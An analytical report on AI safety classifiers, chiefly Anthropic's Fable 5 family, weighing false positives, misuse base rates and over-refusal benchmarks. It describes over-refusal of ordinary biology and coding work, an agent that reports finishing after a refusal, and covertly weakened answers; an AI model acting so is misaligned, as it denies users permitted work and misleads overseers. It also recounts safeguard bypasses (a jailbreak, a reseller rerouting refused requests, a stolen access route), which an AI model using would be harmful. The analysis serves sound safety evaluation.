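Anthropic released the retrained classifier on August 7, a little over eight weeks after launch, which fits its estimate of the delay. Nobody could use Fable 5 for almost three of those weeks because of a US export-control order, so biology users faced the broad block for about 40 days. Anthropic might have needed longer to retrain the classifier without launching the model, because it keeps Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to help find false positives, and an unreleased model has no such traffic.

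Anthropic also reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't comparable to the 0.05% from January, because a session contains many requests and the new figure also covered cybersecurity and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). If a session averages 20 requests and each affected session has one fallback, 5% of sessions is 0.25% of requests.

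The average also doesn't show how biologists were affected. If 2% of sessions were about biology and every one of them ended in a fallback, Anthropic could still correctly say that more than 95% of all sessions involved no fallback.

Anthropic told users whenever a fallback occurred for cybersecurity, biology or distillation, but initially didn't tell them when it restricted requests about developing frontier language models. After criticism, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make those safeguards visible. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Users can't complain about a safeguard if they don't know it was triggered, so a company that hides one loses a way to find its mistakes.

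### The safety margin

Anthropic made Fable 5's blocks broad partly on purpose, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains for cybersecurity. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless as a safety margin, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

A wide margin catches harmful requests that look mild, and it also gives some protection against jailbreaks that lower the classifier's score only slightly. Suppose a request for working attack code would normally score 0.9 and an attacker's rewording brings it down to 0.6. A threshold of 0.7 would let it through, but one of 0.4 would still stop it. With the lower threshold, the rewording may work only on requests that were already close to the threshold, most of which are harmless.

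When the margin is wide, a reported jailbreak may therefore have unblocked only harmless requests. In June, researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the researchers had unblocked only routine defensive work that fell within the margin. Widening the margin creates more of these minor bypasses, because more harmless requests are blocked.

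Anthropic later published a fuller list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should stop, in four categories:

- **Prohibited use**, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid, which they should always block.
- **High-risk dual use**, such as penetration testing, in which a security professional attacks a client's system with permission. Fable 5 blocks this too, until Anthropic has better ways to restrict access to people it trusts.
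- **Low-risk dual use**, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction as part of the margin.
- **Benign use**, such as debugging or installing security patches, which the classifiers aren't meant to block but sometimes do.

The list shows which losses Anthropic chose and which were accidents. It chose to turn away the penetration tester, and would do so even with a perfect classifier. It would rather answer many of the low-risk requests, but blocks them because its classifier can't reliably separate them from dangerous ones. A better classifier would help with those and with the debugging requests blocked by mistake, but only a policy change would help the penetration tester.

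Anthropic said it aimed to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find, and to let it find the rest. This entry on the list comes close to the cost rule because it depends on how much an answer adds to what an attacker could already do.

Anthropic didn't follow that principle closely in its response to the Amazon report. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but the blocks prevented little additional harm because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this in its announcement but didn't say how large the increase was.

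### Narrowing the biology block

In August, Anthropic loosened its restrictions on biology. By then the over-blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, and some users had seen sessions stop in the middle of a task. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment on the new rules. After the change, questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology would usually reach Fable 5, and doctors would get more help with clinical work.

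Anthropic has described the resulting 85% reduction in two ways. In August it said biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% across its products. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published the next month, gives the same figure for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. These are different quantities. If 800 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks had been elementary questions and 200 had been professional research, cutting only the elementary ones by 85% would leave 320 fallbacks, an overall drop of 68%.

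On either reading, the change helped some users much more than others. Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, which had by then replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback for biology. Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Despite the reported 85% improvement, a toxicologist could have found her work blocked as often as before, although the fallback model's answers were probably better than in June.

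A drop in fallbacks also doesn't show by itself whether a classifier misses more misuse. Suppose a thousand biology requests used to fall back, one of them from someone planning an attack, and now 150 do. The reduction is 85% whether the dangerous request is among the 150 that still fall back or the 850 that the classifier now lets through. To find out which, a company has to run the old and new classifiers on requests it knows to be harmful. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but its announcement included no recall figure for either version.

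### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, brought a similar change to cybersecurity. Anthropic's announcement says that the new safeguards block 60% fewer false positives, and ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* repeated that claim. The announcement later says, more exactly, that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. An intervention can be a correct block, so this isn't a false-positive rate.

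Part of the fall also came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the readable form of a program, which Fable 5 often refused to do. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to be searching because they don't have the source. Some of the fall may have come from undoing the tightening that followed the Amazon report.

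There is separate evidence that harmless work got through more easily. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model, researchers used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 cybersecurity traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5. This is a better test than counting interventions because it covers only work judged harmless. However, it can't include people who gave up on Claude after earlier blocks, and it depends on the judging model being right.

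The system card also covers recall. Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests, scoring at or near the top of the scale. This is some evidence that the looser setting didn't create an obvious weakness. But a saturated test can't show small differences, and a classifier that catches nearly all the examples in a fixed set may still miss requests that attackers invent later. Anthropic tested resistance to jailbreaks separately and found no evidence of a jailbreak in its most severe category.

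Anthropic still kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1, on the grounds that the model was better at cyberattacks. A wide margin is consistent with fewer false positives if the classifier has improved or the list of blocked subjects has shrunk, and both seem to have happened here. Under the cost rule, a more capable model justifies a stricter cut-off, provided that the extra capability would help attackers and they couldn't get it elsewhere.

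Fable 5.2 followed on November 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards in the same two fields, cybersecurity and biology. It also describes an expansion of the programmes that give vetted organisations access to Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and that Anthropic considers the new model's safeguards as strong as the previous model's.

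The 60% and 55% reductions can't be combined into a total, because the first measures cybersecurity interventions in one coding product and the second measures blocked requests in a set of early tests. Without a current block rate to start from, the reductions show the direction of change but little about how often Fable 5.2 blocks a legitimate request.

The published settings for Anthropic's other models are mostly lists of subjects. Requests to Opus 5 and 5.5 may go to Opus 4.8 instead if they involve penetration testing, writing exploits or scanning compiled programs for vulnerabilities. Anthropic warns that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a user can lose access to the better model because of text she never typed.

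### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI reported 84% recall and 65% precision for the second check in GPT-5's biology safeguards, though it has since replaced that model. These figures don't determine a false-positive rate, which also depends on the ratio of harmless to harmful examples in the test set. Suppose the set had 100 harmful examples. The check caught 84 of them, and if those were 65% of everything it flagged, it also flagged about 45 harmless examples. The false-positive rate would be 45% if the set had 100 harmless examples, but 4.5% if it had 1,000.

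OpenAI said it preferred recall to precision. It accepted that about a third of the flags on that test would be mistaken, and the classifier still missed about one harmful example in six. OpenAI could have missed fewer by lowering the threshold further, so it too was giving some weight to the people it would wrongly block.

Users of OpenAI's later models describe blocks that resemble the early Fable 5 experience. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on the company's forum, the user csernab reports that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex became much less useful for biology after the release of GPT-5.6. The blocked work included debugging code, searching for papers and summarising results. The poster saw a message about safety risks from biological research, with an invitation for eligible researchers to apply for Trusted Access, OpenAI's programme for vetted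 users. The poster thought this access seemed to be available only in the United States, or was hard for an individual to get.

This is one person's account, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. But a test built from biology questions could miss this kind of error, since some of the wrongly blocked tasks were ordinary programming in a biology project.

None of the block rates above covers Google's Gemini models, so they can't show whether Google is stricter or looser than Anthropic. Google is working with Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft to draft a shared industry scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic's early version scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, and how easy it is to discover and turn into an attack. A company could use such a scale to rank the misuse its classifier misses by severity. The draft has no equivalent for wrongful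 blocks, so a company couldn't use it to rank losing a week of vaccine research as worse than losing a recipe.

### Targets and broad blocks

Anthropic has chosen these settings in two different ways. One is to fix a target in advance, as with the 2025 caps on false positives. Cunningham and colleagues similarly calibrated several of their systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations before comparing how well each resisted attack. An outsider can check whether a system meets such a target and argue that the target is too high or too low.

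Anthropic initially restricted Fable 5 by subject, blocking nearly all of biology at launch and narrowing the block as its classifier improved. It promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could, but neither the launch announcement nor the August revision states a maximum false-positive rate or a minimum recall.

The broad block could still have been the right decision. If a classifier can't tell a question about blood tests from one about making a virus more contagious, the company has to treat them alike and decide based on the average risk across the whole subject. Suppose a diverted answer costs a user $1 on average and one biology request in a million is dangerous. Diverting them all is worthwhile if it prevents more than $1 million of expected harm for each dangerous request. Given what Anthropic says about Fable 5's abilities, that figure isn't outlandish. Once the classifier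 can separate out the blood test questions, the company should let them through, because their much lower risk doesn't justify diverting them.

This reasoning supports a broad block for as long as the classifier is crude, so it matters how quickly the company improves the classifier and who is still waiting. People with everyday health questions waited about two months. Anthropic required professional biologists to verify who they were before getting access, and in September it was still sending life sciences research and development questions to its Opus models. By then it had enrolled the first participants in its verification programme for life scientists, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

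## How much misuse is there to stop?

The argument for Fable 5's broad biology block used invented numbers for how often a biology request is dangerous and how much harm diverting it prevents. Real numbers are hard to get, but Anthropic has some evidence from an accident that left its biology classifiers off for part of its traffic for almost a year.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic uses contractors to talk to its models and rate the answers. The company disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its bioweapons classifiers did not run on these contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges with the models in that time.

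Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message from the period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations might have been dual-use.

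Sixty-two transcripts in 133 million exchanges is a suspected misuse rate of about one in 2 million. No misuse was confirmed, and if "a handful" means five, about one in 27 million exchanges was possibly dual-use. Sonnet 5 may also have missed some harmful conversations, particularly any that looked like ordinary science.

If the classifiers had run at the 0.05% refusal rate that Anthropic later reported, they would have blocked about 66,500 of these exchanges. Almost all of the blocked exchanges would have come from people doing their jobs.

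But contractors are a poor sample of the public. They were at work, often on assigned tasks, and most of their conversations were short, whereas a weapons project might take months. An attacker would also find it easier to open an account than to get hired. Still, outside vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have found a job at one of them. In a separate incident, a few contractors broke the rules by using a stolen route to reach models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, that route gave access to Mythos Preview without its biology classifiers.

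The sample is also far too small to include the rarest and most dangerous users. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates that about 0.3 in a million capable laboratory biologists would try to make a virus for an attack in a given year. Even if all 50,000 contractors had been such biologists, Anthropic should have expected about 0.014 attackers among them over eleven months. If the true rate were ten times higher, there would still be an 87% chance of finding none. The accident is good evidence that biological misuse is not common, but it doesn't show whether there are a few dangerous people or none.

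Anthropic took the gap as a sign that it probably has similar gaps it doesn't know about. A stricter threshold on screened traffic won't stop an attacker who finds a route the classifier doesn't screen.

### Scientists with unclear aims

Anthropic also actively looks for misuse, and its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some were plainly malicious. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, using Claude to build malware and rebuild it whenever security software caught it. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and test-fired one, apparently without success. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the Yemeni group's requests but not all, partly because the group split its work across sessions so that no single session revealed the purpose.

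The extent of misuse is much less clear in biology. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The company also describes five cases from its wider investigations, all involving working scientists, and does not claim that any of them intended harm.

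| Research | What the classifier did |
|---|---|
| Grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity, with the work planned at a military institute | Blocked it |
| Study of how bird flu adapts to mammals | Confined it to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Grant application on how relatives of smallpox evade immunity | Allowed it, given its focus on weakening the virus |
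| Atlas of animal venoms, with a tool for designing new molecules | Largely allowed it |
| Redesign of toxins for a national research programme | Largely allowed it |

The first two rows show how differently a block can turn out. The chikungunya request came through a platform that resold access to Claude. Its developers had built a system that identified requests Claude would refuse and sent them to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the code, which the developers had described to it as a fix for over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages over several weeks with old models, which Anthropic estimated gave mainly clerical help. That block prevented something, but how much depends on what a better model would have added.

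Anthropic points to the precautions these users took, such as hiding their location and using throwaway email addresses. But the company doesn't offer Claude in the regions concerned, so a scientist there who only wanted to cure a disease would have to hide too. The regional restrictions don't as easily explain why the toxin researcher told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. That instruction could be a sign of a weapons programme or of somebody protecting unpublished work.

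### What is a false positive when nobody knows the intent?

Counting false positives requires knowing which requests are legitimate. Blocking the venom atlas would have been a false positive if the researcher wanted painkillers and a correct block if the researcher wanted a paralysing agent, and the requests could be worded identically in both cases. Anthropic's investigators couldn't tell which it was even with weeks of messages and account records, and a classifier that scores a single exchange has much less information.

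Even an honest answer from the researcher might not reveal whether her work would contribute to a weapon. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists to develop biological weapons, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in a programme like that could truthfully tell an AI company that she was working on a vaccine.

Some misuse can be identified without knowing who the user is. For example, a file that matches a known child abuse image is misuse regardless of who sent it. Such matches led to 12,614 of the 15,079 reports Anthropic made to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026.

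One response is to define errors by content, as Anthropic does by counting a block as a false positive only if the content falls outside its restricted scope. This makes the false-positive rate measurable, but choosing the scope becomes the hard judgement. A company could cut its rate for virology to zero without helping any virologist, simply by declaring all of virology restricted.

The cost rule is better because it requires only the probability that a request like this one leads to harm. Suppose 1,000 laboratories send the same question and one of them works for a weapons programme. A classifier that reads only the question has to block all of them or none, so it will either wrongly block 999 laboratories or miss one. Even when blocking is right, the 999 lose something, and reading the text more accurately won't help them, because all 1,000 sent the same text. Anthropic reached a similar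 conclusion from its five cases. It now thinks that, for highly technical dual-use work, the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to trusted users.

The base rate is also uncertain because the scientists' intent is unknown. The 35 research efforts could include no weapons projects or several.

### How much does a model help?

AI models help attackers to different degrees in planning and in laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who could use Claude 4 models without safeguards got much higher marks from biodefence experts than those who had only the internet, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. A similar 2023 experiment with older models found no significant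 difference.

Someone with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) put 153 people with little laboratory experience into an equipped lab for eight weeks. Participants received objectives but no protocols for tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers off.

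Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). AI made no detectable difference, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The success rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the internet-only rate to 2.6 times that rate (95% confidence interval).

The models look more useful when partial progress is counted. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models were good at step-by-step instructions but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong. Both groups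 named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

These were models from mid-2025, and later ones are better at the parts where the novices got stuck. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on designing DNA fragments, disguising them from DNA suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Every model beat the median expert on all three tasks. In a real laboratory, a robot running code from an older OpenAI model assembled the DNA correctly in all three attempts. A robot could replace some of the manual skill that a novice lacks. However, this was a standard procedure with a commercial kit, and a human assistant set it up, so it is a long way from making a working virus.

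Some researchers think the difficulty of laboratory work was never much protection. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments lean too heavily on tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that is hard to put into words. Their case study is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows what a person can learn alone with a strong motive, which students in a trial don't have, but it doesn't show that an amateur could make a virus.

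The main evidence about current models comes from the companies that make them. Anthropic concluded that its models may significantly help relevant attackers with novel weapons but fall short of its threshold. It has changed that threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic may have given the model too little computing power on one biology test to show its full ability.

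### A few successes could be enough

Righetti's estimate shows how a tiny number of attackers can produce a large expected harm. He considers only individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. His model multiplies the number of people with a given level of training by the share who could make a virus and carry out the plan, and by the share of those who would try. It then multiplies the result by the chance that the attack sets off an epidemic, about 20%, and by the deaths that would follow, about 2.5 million.

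He puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15% a year without AI help. If AI lets an extra 10% of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps attackers plan, and nobody adds safeguards, he estimates that the chance rises to 1.0%. Dividing both figures by the 20% implies roughly one capable attempt every 130 years without AI and one every 20 years with it.

Yet expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase Righetti values at about $100 billion. The 90% range for the higher figure is 1,200 to 305,000 deaths. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the work gave a lower central estimate of 8,000.

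Hong and colleagues found no sign that the models of mid-2025 had reached Righetti's threshold, but they couldn't firmly rule it out. The top of their interval would be 2.6 times a 6.6% success rate, a rise of nearly 11 percentage points. Their participants were also mostly undergraduates, and the procedure was only a stand-in for the dangerous one.

States and other well-resourced groups can already make known weapons, so the concern is that AI would help them create something worse. The blogger thezvi (2026) relays Anthropic's estimates in *Anthropic Risk Report*: a 1–10% chance that a given group makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives a risk of between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group per decade. Ten such groups would bring the risk to between 1 in 20,000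 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range in the Risk Report.

thezvi thinks even the top of that range is too low. He argues that large states would be much more likely than 1–10% to try if they expected to succeed, and that the history of accidents makes the odds of release look far too small. The US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, which Anthropic cites in defence of its biology block, supports him on the first point. It judges that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

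### The same help elsewhere

The cost formula counts only the harm that an answer adds, so blocking requests may prevent little harm even if the risk from biological weapons is large. There is good evidence that many answers add little. Hong's internet-only group did about as well as the group with AI. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, several leading models refused every request to disguise DNA from screening, but two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers, rarely refused anything. Those two models also beat the median expert. If Claude refuses to help an attacker with that task, the attacker can use one of them instead, much as the chikungunya platform switched to a competitor.

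This argument is strongest for tasks that freely available models already do well. It is much weaker for help that only the best model can give, as Anthropic says of Fable 5. The benefit of blocking those requests shrinks as other models catch up, so a company would have to repeat the comparison every few months.

The argument that an attacker could get the answer elsewhere is weaker when the other source is a competitor's model. If each of three companies answers a dangerous question because the other two would, all three answer it, even though by all refusing they could have left the attacker with a worse model. This problem doesn't arise with a textbook or an open-weight model, which no company can withdraw.

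### How wide is the range?

The base rate depends heavily on what counts as misuse. The table uses invented volumes of 100 billion requests a year for the whole service, 1,000 a month for each of the 35 research efforts, and 1,000 in total for a lone attacker. The contractor rows use the real totals.

| What counts as misuse | Rate |
|---|---|
| All 35 state-linked research efforts | 1 in 240,000 |
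| Five of the 35 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| All 62 flagged contractor transcripts | 1 in 2.1 million |
| Five of the 62 | 1 in 27 million |
| Lone attackers able to make a virus, on Righetti's higher estimate | 1 in 2 billion |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of more than 8,000, but this affects the best threshold less than it seems to. The formula for the threshold multiplies the base rate by the harm from each miss, so the threshold depends on the total harm that blocking prevents. If the same yearly harm comes from fewer requests, each of those requests is more harmful, and the best threshold stays about the same.

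That total is also very uncertain. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 means hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, which implies that the event itself would cause tens of trillions. If it caused $20 trillion, the Risk Report's range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade would mean expected damage of between $100 million and $40 billion a year. A classifier that prevented half of that would be worth between $50 million and $20 billion a year.

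With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the same service would make 50 million wrongful blocks a year, which would cost $500 million at the earlier invented figure of $10 each. The classifier's benefit would then range from a tenth of that cost to 40 times as much. If attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, the benefit would be zero across the whole range.

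## Who is wrongly blocked, and how can they be counted?

The estimate of 50 million wrongful blocks a year assumed a known false-positive rate. A real company has to measure that rate, and blocking a request removes much of the evidence needed to do so.

### Why wrongful blocks go uncounted

When a classifier blocks a harmless request, there is no answer to inspect, and nothing happens afterwards to reveal the mistake. A bank has the same problem when it refuses a loan, because it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

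Some wrongly blocked users reword the request and try again. If the second version gets through, the company's records contain a block followed by a success, just as they would if an attacker had got past the classifier. The user has little reason to complain because she got what she wanted.

Other users leave after being wrongly blocked. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions. Anthropic can see when a customer sends fewer requests, but the reason could also be the price or a better competitor.

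A few wrongly blocked users complain in public. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to help rewrite salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity, in a different programming language. He had spent some time writing detailed instructions and a testing plan, but the classifier flagged the request immediately, presumably because the software is for biology, and the system offered to send it to Opus 4.8. Patro maintains the program and could write about this on his laboratory website, whereas a student with the same problem would probably have told a friend.

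After a few blocks, some users stop asking. A toxicologist who has learned that questions about poisons get blocked will ask them elsewhere, and the company will have no record of those questions.

Automated work can stop without anyone noticing why. According to Anthropic's system card, when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 through the programming interface, the system blocks it and tries a weaker model only if the developer has arranged for that. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) points out that one refusal can stop a whole protein-design pipeline, in which a model runs a series of specialised programs. If a pipeline has 20 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of being blocked, about a third of runs will fail. The company counts only one block for each failed run and never sees the requests that would have followed.

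*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) describes a worse possibility, in which an AI agent responding to a break-in on a computer network has a request refused halfway through, leaves the system exposed and reports that it has finished.

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

Wrongful blocks are even harder to count when users can't see the safeguard, as with Fable 5's original limits on frontier language model development. Anthropic introduced these limits because it worried about speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards. According to the original system card passage, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Fable 5 would still answer the restricted requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the numbers inside the model as it worked.

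A secretly weakened answer can do more harm than a refusal. An engineer who sees a refusal can try another tool, but one who gets a poor answer may spend a week building on it or decide that the model isn't very good at her subject.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that AI researchers found the passage, one paragraph in a 319-page document, within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, said it was appalling to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Anthropic apologised the next day, June 10, and replaced the hidden limits with a visible fallback to Opus 4.8.

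Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the safeguards. In a fuller statement, which Willison (2026) also reproduces, the company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, with "very few false positives". This is plausible, because attackers who can't tell when a classifier has caught them can't easily search for a wording that works, so the company needs less of a safety margin. But hiding the safeguards also meant that nobody outside Anthropic could check the claim about false positives.

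### How an average hides a profession

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. A rate that is small overall can be much higher for the organisations affected. If they sent 0.1% of the traffic, 30% of their requests would have received a weakened answer. If they were heavy users and sent 1% of the traffic, 3% would have. Anthropic presumably meant to affect most of these requests, since it was targeting AI developers, but wrongful blocks can be just as concentrated.

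Imagine a service that receives 10 million requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of them, or 5,000. Toxicologists send 0.1% of the requests, or 10,000. If all the wrongful blocks fall on toxicologists, the classifier stops half of everything they ask, while everyone else has no trouble. The general formula is

group's block rate = overall block rate × group's share of blocks ÷ group's share of traffic.

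Even if only a fifth of the wrongful blocks fell on toxicologists, they would have 10% of their requests wrongly blocked, 200 times the average rate.

The overall rate of wrongful blocks can also fall because the people being blocked stop using the service. If half of the toxicologists give up, the rest send 5,000 requests and receive 2,500 wrongful blocks, so the overall rate falls from 0.05% to about 0.025%. If they all give up, the rate falls to zero, and the company could truthfully announce that it had eliminated false positives even though it had lost all its toxicologist users.

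A company can look for this without knowing its users' jobs. It can calculate the share of active accounts that have had more than, say, one request in ten blocked, then track whether those accounts stop sending requests.

### Testing with harmless questions

Outsiders can't see a company's traffic, but they can send a model harmless questions and count the refusals. XSTest, the first test designed for this purpose, used 250 handwritten prompts that were safe but resembled unsafe ones. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, those that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

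These tests avoid the problem of unknown intent, because the tester wrote or chose the questions. They generally don't show whether a refusal came from the model or a classifier, although the user gets no answer either way.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a small test run before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. The tester took 120 multiple-choice exam questions from a standard set, 15 in each of eight subjects, and sent them to Fable 5 through Claude Code. The system blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It also blocked 11 in virology, nine in college chemistry and eight in college medicine, but none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

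The overall figure of 36% means little because it depends on how many biology questions the tester included. The figures for single subjects are more informative, but each is based on only 15 questions. A result of 15 blocks out of 15 is compatible with a true block rate of 78%, and a result of none out of 15 is compatible with a rate of 22%. A biology teacher could nevertheless have found Fable 5 nearly useless at the time, even though Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of all sessions.

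Weidener and colleagues tested requests closer to professional research. They wrote 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the protein involved. One task asks for a new protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is an ordinary human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin on a US list of controlled agents in the dual-use version. In May 2026, they sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and had other language models classify most of the responses. Llama 3.3 70B refused 0.1% of the time and Kimi K2.6 94.6%.

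A model that refuses often may be careful, or it may refuse most requests regardless of risk. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use versions but also 91.5% of the benign ones, so the risk of the request made hardly any difference. Grok 4.20 ranked seventh in overall refusals but distinguished best between the two, refusing 81.7% of the dual-use versions and 3.0% of the benign ones. Weidener and colleagues therefore rank models by the gap between those two rates, which is 78.7 percentage points for Grok 4.20 and 3.8 for Kimi K2.6.

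The gap is a better measure than the refusal rate, but unlike the cost rule, it gives a percentage point of either error equal weight. Claude Opus 4.5 refused all of the dual-use versions and 32.9% of the benign ones. Its gap is smaller than Grok 4.20's, but a company might still prefer Claude for a service where misuse was common and very harmful.

We can compare two versions of Opus without any such judgement about costs. Both refused every dual-use prompt, but Opus 4.7 also refused 76.6% of the benign prompts, more than twice as many as Opus 4.5. All of the newer version's extra refusals on this test were therefore of legitimate research requests. Its strictness might still help against jailbreaks or disguised requests, which the test didn't include.

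The benchmark may undercount wrongful refusals. A model improves its score by refusing the dual-use prompts, even though they describe legitimate research. For example, a protein designed to bind tightly to a toxin might make a good antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that only expert review could show which of these refusals were justified. They also count a response as a refusal only if the model declines or deflects. Many of the other responses to benign prompts were partial answers that left out something substantial, and a scientist might have found some no more useful than a refusal.

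*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covered more of biology. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 prompts, of which 144 were harmless questions that a model should answer. Many of these were deliberately close to the boundary between harmless and harmful, such as general questions about virology or bioweapons. Most of the 52 models tested answered over 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the fewest, 76.3%, and was also the best at refusing the other 398 prompts. The Claude models' mistakes were mostly near the boundary, so somebody studying basic molecular biology would have been refused less often than these figures suggest.

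Some models took both tests, with very different results.

| Model | Benign protein-design prompts refused (Weidener and colleagues) | Harmless biology questions refused (Marshall and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | about 2% or less |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | about 2% or less |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 2% to 5% |

Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Marshall and colleagues' harmless prompts tend to be short and conceptual, while Weidener and colleagues ask for detailed design procedures. GPT-5.5 may therefore serve a biology student well but frustrate a protein engineer. Refusal rates also vary widely by task within protein design. When the target was a harmless human protein, Anthropic's four models refused 10.1% of requests to predict a structure but 83.6% of requests to design an enzyme.

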